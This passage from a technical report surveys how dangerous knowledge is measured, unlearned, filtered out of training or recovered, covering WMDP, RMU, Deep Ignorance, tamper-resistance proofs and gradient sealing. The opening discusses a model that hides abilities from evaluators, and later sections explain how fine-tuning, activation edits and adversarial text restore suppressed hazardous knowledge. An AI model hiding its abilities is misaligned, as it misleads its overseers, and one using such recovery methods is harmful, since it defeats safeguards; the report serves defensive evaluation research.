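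Needing many examples doesn't prove that the training taught the model something new, either. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover answers to multiple-choice questions that the model could already give when shown the password. The number also depends on when the model learned to hide the ability, as the toy experiment showed. In reinforcement learning, it isn't clear what to count. The 50 training rounds described above used no demonstrations, but the model made 32,000 attempts, of which 3,200 were selected for training.

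The content of the training examples is more informative than their number. When the testers trained Cedar on one solved science question, its score at tic-tac-toe rose by 41 points, to 100 percent. A science question cannot teach tic-tac-toe, so Cedar must already have known how to play. This evidence still needs a control, because some honest models also improve on tasks unrelated to their training. One programming example raised an honest Llama model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as an example from those tasks did. An evaluator should therefore give the same examples to a comparable model known to be honest and look for a much larger gain in the suspect model. When the examples resemble the test, it also helps to change the details of the test, because a model that had only memorised the winning moves at tic-tac-toe would start losing to an opponent who played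 differently.

Wallace and colleagues used fine-tuning both to elicit ability gpt-oss already had and to try to teach it more. The released model scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused them, so much of its later gain on those questions came from elicitation. The machine-written exercises in finding errors in protocols were meant to teach, since early experiments had shown that models fell furthest short of experts at this task. The paper reports separate results for a version with only its refusals removed, so readers can estimate how much the further training added.

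An attacker can do both with an open-weight model, so the developer's claim has to cover both. The developer also has to state a limit on the training. With enough data and computing time, further training could replace nearly everything the model had learned, so a claim that no amount of training would produce the ability would be false for almost any large model.

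## Removing knowledge after training: the WMDP benchmark and RMU

Further training can also make a model no longer show particular knowledge or skills, which is called unlearning. A developer who did this successfully could claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, not just that it refuses to share it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) said that, ideally, the model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when people try to extract the knowledge, ask in another language or fine-tune the model a little. It added that unlearning often falls short of this.

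### What the WMDP questions measure

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants worked out what an attacker would need to know at each stage of an attack and wrote questions about it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

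A public test that asked for weapon recipes would help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge close to the hazard, such as a precursor or component. For example, research on making viruses more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, so a model that knows nothing about it probably can't help much to develop them.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. They also tested the model Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. It scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones, but the withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so the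 check doesn't show how well a score predicts help with an actual weapon.

The test takes whichever of the letters A to D has the highest logit as the model's answer, even if the model would have written a refusal. Guessing gives 25 percent. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly among the options for the rest, its expected score $s$ is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

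By this formula, Zephyr-7B's original biology score of 63.7 percent corresponds to knowing about 52 percent of the answers, and a score of 25 percent corresponds to knowing none. A score of 25 percent doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, because a model that still has the knowledge but can no longer use it when it sees a question would also get that score. *K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, points out that unlearning methods which change a model's parameters generally rest on the assumption that the model's answers to a set of test questions show what knowledge remains.

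### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published the benchmark together with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next.

The developer first collects a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. For biology, the forget set consisted of the research papers on which the WMDP questions were based, and the retain set came from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the questions. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses an early layer, and draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 that stays the same throughout training.

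Training then pushes the chosen layer's activations on hazardous text towards $c \cdot u$, where $c$ is a number that sets how large the activations should become. Let $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ be the activations of the model in training on token $t$, and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ those of the frozen copy. The forget loss is the average squared distance from the target,

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \text{average over hazardous tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,u \rVert^2,$$

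and the retain loss penalises any change on ordinary text,

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \text{average over ordinary tokens of } \lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2.$$

RMU minimises $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, so the target $cu$ is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) has a squared distance of 61 from the target, which training reduces by moving the activations towards it. If the same update shifts an ordinary token's activations from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the squared change is 0.01, which adds 12 to the total loss when $\alpha$ is 1,200, the value used for Zephyr-7B. Training therefore favours updates that move the activations of hazardous text towards the target while barely changing those of ordinary text.

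Later layers can't properly process the unusually large activations they receive whenever the text is hazardous. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the effect came from the size of the activations, and that a random direction worked just as well. They also found that updating three neighbouring layers was enough.

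The table gives the scores before and after RMU, in percent. MMLU is a general-knowledge test.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

No other method they tried on Zephyr-7B came close to this combination. The scores are near chance but still above it, since guessing on the more than 1,200 biology questions would rarely give more than 28 percent. Although the MMLU average stayed stable, Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's introductory virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, and on computer security from 65 to 45. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU removes too much knowledge.

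Two further tests support the interpretation that RMU removed the knowledge. In the first, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. The second used GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply with a request. GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but after RMU the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. The GCG test used only one prompt on biology and one on cybersecurity.

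Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU might hide knowledge more than remove it, since it changes only three layers. When they unlearned cybersecurity in another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the forget set, its performance returned. They considered this outside their claim, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning after all other training. The result also doesn't show whether the knowledge had been hidden or removed, since the forget set contains the hazardous knowledge and may have taught it to the model again.

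### Recovering knowledge that had seemed to be gone

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) removed most of that ambiguity in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They fine-tuned the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which contains material the model was supposed to keep and none of the hazardous material. The model's biology score rose from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, or about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273. Ten examples on other subjects could not have taught it those answers, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

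They also recovered the knowledge without any training. By comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models, they identified directions associated with the unlearning and cancelled them while the model ran. The unlearned model's score rose to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for the original. This method left the parameters exactly as RMU had produced them, so the knowledge was almost certainly still stored there.

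Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on NPO, an unlearning method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, and on ordinary refusal training.

| Biology score (%), by test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adversarial text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
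| Altering activations, parameters unchanged | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

Without an attack, a model trained only to refuse questions on these subjects scored lower on WMDP than either unlearned model, even though the test ignores written refusals. A chance-level score therefore cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that withholds it. RMU hid knowledge better than refusal training from anyone reading the intermediate layers, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results with probes, but it was weaker against the other three attacks in the table.

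Most of these attacks need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. Adversarial text is a partial exception, because although Łucki and colleagues needed the model's parameters to find it, anyone who has it can type it into an ordinary prompt. They used a modified version of GCG, the search method that had failed for Li and colleagues, so the earlier failure applied only to one form of the attack.

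### Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 and not in 1948. If unlearning has truly removed the date from a model, the final parameters should look the same in both cases, apart from the random variation of training. In the notation of information theory, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the original parameters and $U$ the unlearning method, then

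$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

which means that the parameters after unlearning reveal nothing about the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they devised a test that approximates it. They assembled facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century. Knowing when a treaty was signed, for example, doesn't help anyone guess the date of an unrelated earthquake. They applied unlearning to all the facts, then split them at random, fine-tuned the model on 628 and tested it on the other 157. If training on the 628 facts brings back the other 157, the model must still have contained them after unlearning.

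Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and tried RMU and two other unlearning methods, on dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

For facts the model had learned in its original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 percent, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged other abilities. Giving the original model the same retraining is a sensible control, because practice with the question format might raise any model's score. But the rate slightly exaggerates how much knowledge survived, since correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 60 percent, a model that only guessed would score 25 percent and still have a recovery rate of 42 percent. At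 a rate of 88 percent, the unlearned model would score 52.8 percent and keep about four fifths of the original's advantage over guessing.

They also fine-tuned the model on the birthdays of invented people, then applied unlearning to those facts. Their results suggest that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from the original training. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts because researchers can be sure the model never saw them before. These benchmarks may therefore make unlearning methods look more durable than they would be against weapons knowledge from the original training.

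### Attempts to make removal last

If a few examples can undo unlearning, a developer might train the model to resist those examples. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for open-weight models, called TAR. During training, the software repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous material. It then adjusts the original so that the attacked copy still performs badly on that material. If $a(\theta)$ denotes the parameters after attack $a$, TAR looks for parameters that minimise

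$$\lambda_1 \cdot \text{average over attacks of } L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta)) \;+\; \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{resist}}$ is high when the attack has restored the knowledge, $L_{\text{retain}}$ protects ordinary abilities, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between them. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that WMDP scores stayed near chance after most of the fine-tuning attacks they tried.

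Later that year, Qi and colleagues examined TAR and a similar defence and found that small changes to an attack, such as another random seed or different training settings, could defeat safeguards that had appeared durable. An attacker can keep whichever variation works, so a claim of durability should not rest on an average over attacks. In their formal statement of the problem, Deeb and Roger judge an unlearning method by the most successful attack against it.

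A model can also resist fine-tuning without having lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that some methods aim specifically to make fine-tuning slower or harder. A model trained this way might take thousands of steps to relearn a subject even though its parameters still contain the knowledge, and an attack that doesn't use fine-tuning might extract it.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed applying unlearning to a model and then distilling it, which means training a new network to imitate its outputs. The new network starts from random or heavily disturbed parameters, so it is unlikely to inherit knowledge that the first model kept but no longer expressed. They found that this resisted relearning much better than unlearning alone. However, the method requires a large part of a second training run, and any hazardous knowledge that still shows in the first model's outputs can pass to the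 second.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports that 32 steps of fine-tuning closed over half the gap between a model unlearned with SimNPO, a refinement of NPO, and the model before unlearning. Tang and Khanna add a term to the training loss that draws together the activations for different wordings of a forgotten text and pushes them away from those for ordinary text. This improved the overall unlearning score of five existing methods on three benchmarks, including WMDP. They say it also makes forgotten knowledge harder to recover, but it does not prevent recovery. The method deliberately gives forgotten material a distinct place in the model's activations, and there is no reason to expect this in a model that had never seen the material.

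*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to mid-2026, focusing on methods that adjust parameters through training. The researchers distinguish between a model that stops expressing knowledge, one that represents it more weakly, and one that has truly forgotten it. In their view, only true forgetting is an adequate defence when the knowledge is hazardous, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. They also conclude that WMDP and similar benchmarks measure suppression well but can't be used to certify removal.

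### What a test of removal should compare against

All of this raises the question of what a model that had really lost the knowledge would look like. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, answer that it should look like a model that never saw the data. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim at this. If $D$ is the full training data and $F$ the part to forget, the reference is a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$. Because training is partly random, they compare the range of models that each process could produce:

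$$\text{Dist}\big(\text{models after unlearning } F,\ \text{models trained on } D \text{ without } F\big) \le \tau.$$

The distance can be measured in parameters or in behaviour, and $\tau$ is the largest difference allowed. By this definition, WMDP measures capability suppression, not unlearning, because it is defined by a subject rather than a particular set of training data. Yoon and colleagues classify RMU as a method that obscures a model's internal representations.

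A reference model that never saw certain virology papers might still answer some questions using what it learned from textbooks, so pushing a model's score as low as possible can take it further from the reference. The gibberish that Yi-34B produced under attack also departs from the reference, because a model with no training on the subject would more likely write something fluent but wrong.

Yoon and colleagues also want tests of derived capabilities, which are skills that a model gained from the data and can use elsewhere. Their example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to maths problems. The model could stop answering those exact problems and still be better at maths from having trained on the solutions. WMDP does not test for derived capabilities either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear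 only in longer tasks, so a developer would also need to test, for example, whether the model can find the fault in a failed experiment.

Finally, training the reference model in the same way as the tested model provides a baseline for relearning tests. Deeb and Roger object that without a baseline, the number of steps a model takes to relearn something means little. The table gives invented scores on hazardous questions, in percent.

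| Further training | Never saw the data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| 10 unrelated examples | 27 | 60 | 27 | 26 |
| 1,000 examples on the subject | 38 | 64 | 39 | 29 |

All four models look alike without further training. Model A's knowledge was only hidden, since training on unrelated examples restored it. Model B behaves like the reference, as it should if the knowledge was removed, although another attack might still reveal a difference. Model C learns more slowly than a model that never saw the data. That may be useful in an open-weight model, but it shows resistance to training rather than a lack of knowledge.

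Yoon and colleagues agree that developers often only need a model not to disclose something, but say that such developers should claim non-disclosure and test for that. They answer the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for comparison by suggesting a smaller retrained model, or a version saved before the data entered training, as long as the developer explains what the substitute leaves out. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term if authors added qualifiers and tied each one to a stated guarantee.

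Under the strict definition, a model can match the reference perfectly and still give a dangerous answer, because the same information may appear elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in part and reply that preventing such answers is a matter of policy, not unlearning. Their position is consistent, but it means a developer in the nerve-agent example would need to show both that the unlearned model matches the reference and that the reference itself can't write the instructions. A developer who filters out the hazardous text before training already has the reference model and needs to show only the second.

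## Leaving knowledge out of training: the Deep Ignorance models

A model trained without any hazardous text should have no hazardous knowledge to suppress. But the developer has to find that text among hundreds of millions of documents, and anyone who downloads the finished model can try to teach it the missing knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

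### The filter and the models

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", which a language model extracted from research papers behind the WMDP biology questions. Documents with at least two of these terms go to the second stage, and the rest, about 92 percent of the web text, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents scores each flagged document, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text. Filtering all the data took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

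The list caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in two test sets, but in one set more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The hazardous test documents came largely from the same collection of papers as the list's terms, so the list may miss a larger share of hazardous text on the open web. A developer who claims that a model was never trained on certain material should therefore report an estimated miss rate.

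Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a mixture with more scientific text and worked instructions. Throughout training, the "strong" filter removed everything the list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used both stages on the final mixture. Some documents appeared twice in the filtered data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

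O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP questions, because they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Three other language models scored at least 50 percent when they were given only the answer options. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868. They also made a second version with 1,076 questions, in which the model is given each option separately and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

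| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | 0 | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, last 50 billion tokens | 0 | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Hazard-related questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related questions, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

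(The paper's tables give somewhat different scores for the same models. By the scores in another table, the unfiltered model's general average would be 57.3 percent.)

The filtered models score about what guessing would give when they aren't shown the answer options, but still beat chance when they are. Corrected for guessing, filtering cuts the share of answers the models know from about 24 percent to between 12 and 14 percent. Some of those remaining answers may come from shortcuts that survived the repair. To check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

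Filtering had little effect on general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a seven-point gain on one reading comprehension test. Removing virology papers is unlikely to have caused that gain, which is only about two points in the other table, so small differences between these models mean little.

Even the unfiltered model had not learned very much. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50 percent on the original biology questions, well below Zephyr-7B's score before RMU. Nobody has shown publicly that the same filter would work as well for a much larger model, which might infer more of the missing material from the biology that remains in the training data.

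Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained after removing toxic and otherwise harmful text from the data, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because a scientific fact appears in only a few documents, whereas a model can produce rude text or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. A developer could use filtering to support a claim that a model lacks the knowledge to make a pathogen more transmissible, but probably not a claim that it never produces insults.

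### Answers supplied in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer unaided and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

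As with the chatbot that needed a technical document, a filtered model that cannot answer a question on its own may be able to answer it with a search tool. A claim based on filtering therefore has to specify which tools the model has and which documents users can supply.

The experiment covers only the easiest use of a document, since each abstract contained the answer. It shows that the filtered models can read and repeat unfamiliar biology, but it does not test whether they can combine several general sources into a plan. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a search tool finds the answer, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may add little danger. This argument is less reassuring for a model that can search hundreds of papers and work out which details matter.

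O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting the filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only. The inability would then hold only for ordinary users, and the company would not need to train two models.

Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on hazardous text, stopped the filtered models from answering correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the document.

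### Resistance to further training

An attacker who has the model's parameters can also try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models twice through the full set of research papers behind the WMDP questions. This took about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, or 17 hours on two graphics processors. They ran the attack four times, updating all the parameters in two runs and a small set of added ones in the other two. The filtered models resisted the attack better than those with circuit breaking alone. In earlier studies, most safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps.

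Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model, but it had no effect on the filtered models' hazard-related scores, as one would expect if those models had never learned the hazardous knowledge.

Still, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of what the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training material may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. They acknowledge that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such material relates to what a model learns from it. The attacker in their own tests had ideal material, because the test questions came from the same papers as the training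 material.

### What a certificate of tamper resistance would have to say

Four attack runs show how a model fares against the attacks used, but a guarantee would also have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines what such a guarantee would mean.

Tamper resistance is the number of training updates an attacker needs to reach a set level of performance on the forbidden task. Let $\theta$ be the released parameters and $A$ an attack, which includes the attacker's training method, step size and choice of which parameters to train. If $L(\theta_t)$ is the expected error on the forbidden task after $t$ updates and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker is aiming for, then

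$$\tau(\theta, A) = \text{the smallest } t \text{ for which } L(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

A certificate is a number $B$ that provably satisfies

$$B \le \tau(\theta, A) \quad \text{for every attack } A \text{ in a stated class.}$$

A certificate of 50,000 would mean that no attack in the class succeeds in fewer than 50,000 updates. An attack outside the class may need only ten, so the class matters as much as the number. If the attacker is allowed to prepare the model before training it, the developer also has to state how much work the preparation takes, since $\tau$ includes only the updates.

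It is tempting to base such a certificate on the absence of information. With a perfect filter, the released parameters $\Theta$ don't depend at all on the excluded documents $D$, so the mutual information between them is zero:

$$I(D;\, \Theta) = 0.$$

This resembles the condition that Deeb and Roger used to define successful unlearning. Rosati and colleagues prove that it gives no useful guarantee of how fast a model can learn the forbidden task.

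Their simplest example has one parameter. The input $x$ is either −1 or 1, the right answer is always equal to $x$, and the model outputs $ax$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing about the right answer. Its error is

$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

which has a slope of −1 at $a = 0$. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the parameter against the slope. With a step size of 1, a single update takes $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model then answers every question correctly. Any certificate that depends only on the amount of information at release has to cover this model too, so for zero information it can never promise more than one update.

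The model learns so quickly because its input already contains everything the task requires, and training only has to connect the input to the output. This is more like learning a skill that builds on permitted knowledge than learning an arbitrary fact. A model that knows a lot of ordinary biochemistry may need little training to apply it to something forbidden. But if the task depends on an unpublished measurement, the attacker's data has to supply that measurement.

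### Same behaviour, different speed

The second part of the argument is that two models can behave identically and still learn at different speeds. Suppose that a model outputs $abx$, where $a$ is 0, and that the right answer is again $x$. The output is 0 whether $b$ is 1 or 10. But the slope with respect to $a$ is $-b$, so the first update changes $a$ more when $b$ is 10. With a step size of 0.01, that update brings the product $ab$ to 0.01 when $b$ is 1 and to 1, the correct value, when $b$ is 10.

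Large networks also allow changes of this kind, where one part grows and another shrinks so that their effects on the output cancel. These changes preserve the information in the parameters and every answer the model gives, but they can make training faster or slower. An attacker who has the parameters can choose the version that trains fastest, so any certificate based on information alone must hold for that version, even if the developer released one that trains slowly.

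Conversely, a model can keep all the information and still take longer to recover an ability. In another small model, Rosati and colleagues prove that moving a forbidden example earlier in training leaves its answer fully readable from the final parameter. But later training on other data weakens the example's effect on the output, so fine-tuning can take longer to restore that effect.

### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

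Rosati and colleagues applied this argument to the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one. They fine-tuned each on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on the other 100. They repeated this after rescaling the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered model to learn more slowly. In exact arithmetic, neither rescaling changes the model's outputs before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in question order.

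| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the other 100 | Median updates to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. The slowed unfiltered model took longer to reach 60 percent than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the tamper resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is "simply" an artifact of how the parameters happened to be scaled.

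The results don't support such a strong conclusion. The paper argues that the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each model, but it speeds up only the filtered one. An unfiltered model sped up the same way might still be well ahead. On the 100 questions that the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model remained six points behind. Rescaling closed more than half of the original gap of about 15 points, and with so few questions the rest could be chance, but these results are less striking than the near-tie in training.

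It is also unclear how much biology the models learned, because the test used the full set of WMDP questions, including those that can be answered by shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on that set, about the same as the filtered model's 45.3 percent after fine-tuning. A model trained on more than a thousand such questions may learn to recognize the right kind of answer without learning any virology.

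The test used 293 updates, about 3 percent of the number in O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and trained on quiz questions, not research papers. It also used plain gradient descent, and Rosati and colleagues note that other training methods need their own analysis. They limit their conclusion about the two models to these runs and this training budget, and say that filtering may still slow an attack.

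Their proof doesn't depend on these experiments. It shows that perfect data filtering alone doesn't let a developer state a minimum number of updates. The developer would also have to prove a limit on how much progress each update can make, for every attack in the class. Nobody has proved such a limit for a large language model.

### Suppression during training

Filtering discards the documents it removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) instead used some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

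They first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 percent of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update, so it makes the model less likely to produce that text. It often damages general abilities when applied to a finished model, but here ordinary training continued between the gradient ascent steps.

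To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive. They counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For each model, they used the training settings that reached this level fastest.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
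|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million tokens | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

At the largest size, suppression had almost no effect on how well the model predicted general text. It damaged performance on biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, somewhat more than filtering alone did. They used a gentler setting at that size, so the growth in the last column can't be attributed to size alone. They trained each model only once but repeated the fine-tuning three times.

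Even the most resistant model caught up after only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01 percent of what it had trained on. The model with filtering alone needed 100,000, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still showed resistance after 305 million. These numbers can't be compared directly, because the models differ in size and subject and the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it has learned enough facts to pass a test.

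Glarou and Jaggi's result is compatible with that of Rosati and colleagues, who prove that missing information doesn't guarantee slow learning. Glarou and Jaggi measured how slowly particular models learned under particular attacks, and they changed more than the information, since suppression also affects how a model responds to later training. Their experiment supports Rosati and colleagues' main point, because models trained on the same filtered text needed very different amounts of fine-tuning.

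Given the proof, a developer can use the figure of 20 times as a measurement for one kind of attack, but not as a certificate. Glarou and Jaggi did not try rescaled versions of their models. Testing these would be a sensible next step, because the advantage would shrink if rescaling helped a suppressed model more than a filtered one.

### Knowledge in removable parameters

A developer can also train a model on the hazardous text but confine what it learns from that text to parameters that are easy to delete. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to do this during the original training. The developer reserves some parameters for the hazardous subject. When the model trains on hazardous documents, the software updates only these parameters. When the model trains on ordinary documents, the software sets them to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training,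 the developer sets them to zero permanently.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which components called routers send each token to only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The method adds training in which hazardous text changes only a designated group of experts and ordinary text changes only the original ones. During training on ordinary text, the original experts can't use the designated group. The hazardous knowledge the original experts already have is supposed to fade through lack of use, and the developer can then remove the designated group.

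Deletion is a stronger basis for an inability claim than suppressing outputs, because an attacker cannot unlock parameters that are no longer there. But the claim covers only what those parameters held. If a hazardous document is mislabeled, the model learns from it as usual, as it would from a document that a filter missed. In the mixture-of-experts version, both kinds of text also change the routers, which remain after the deletion, and knowledge can fade without being removed. A developer who keeps a complete copy for trusted users must protect it from theft. The proof by Rosati and colleagues also applies here, since deleting knowledge does not guarantee that replacing it will take any minimum amount of training.

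### Gradient sealing

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to limit the later training directly. They want a released model to resist learning a forbidden subject, even one it never knew anything about.

Their definition resembles a certificate. It fixes a class of attacks, a maximum score on the forbidden subject and a minimum score on everything else. A model meets the definition if no attack in the class raises its forbidden-subject score above the maximum while keeping its other scores above the minimum, and if the protection itself reduces ordinary performance only slightly. Attacks that ruin the model's general abilities therefore don't count as successes. That exclusion is questionable for weapons knowledge, because somebody who wants one set of instructions may not care whether the model can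 still do other tasks.

They also prove a bound for one small training step. If $\eta$ is the step size, $K$ limits how steeply the forbidden score can rise, and $g_S$ is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden ability, then

$$\text{gain in the forbidden score} \le \eta\, K\, \lVert g_S \rVert + \text{terms of order } \eta^2.$$

A model with a small $g_S$ therefore learns little from the first step. The bound assumes that the directions that matter for the forbidden ability separate cleanly from the rest, and it doesn't cover the thousands of steps that may follow.

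Li, Wang and colleagues make $g_S$ small by using the way units in the network respond to negative inputs. A ReLU unit, the kind used in the ACAS Xu networks, is inactive when its input is negative, so a slight change to that input doesn't change its output. Gradient descent relies on the effects of such changes, so it can't learn through an inactive unit. Many language models use smoother units that behave almost the same way when the input is far below zero. The method trains a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find the units whose inputs rise most. It then trains the original so that forbidden text pushes the inputs of those units far below zero.

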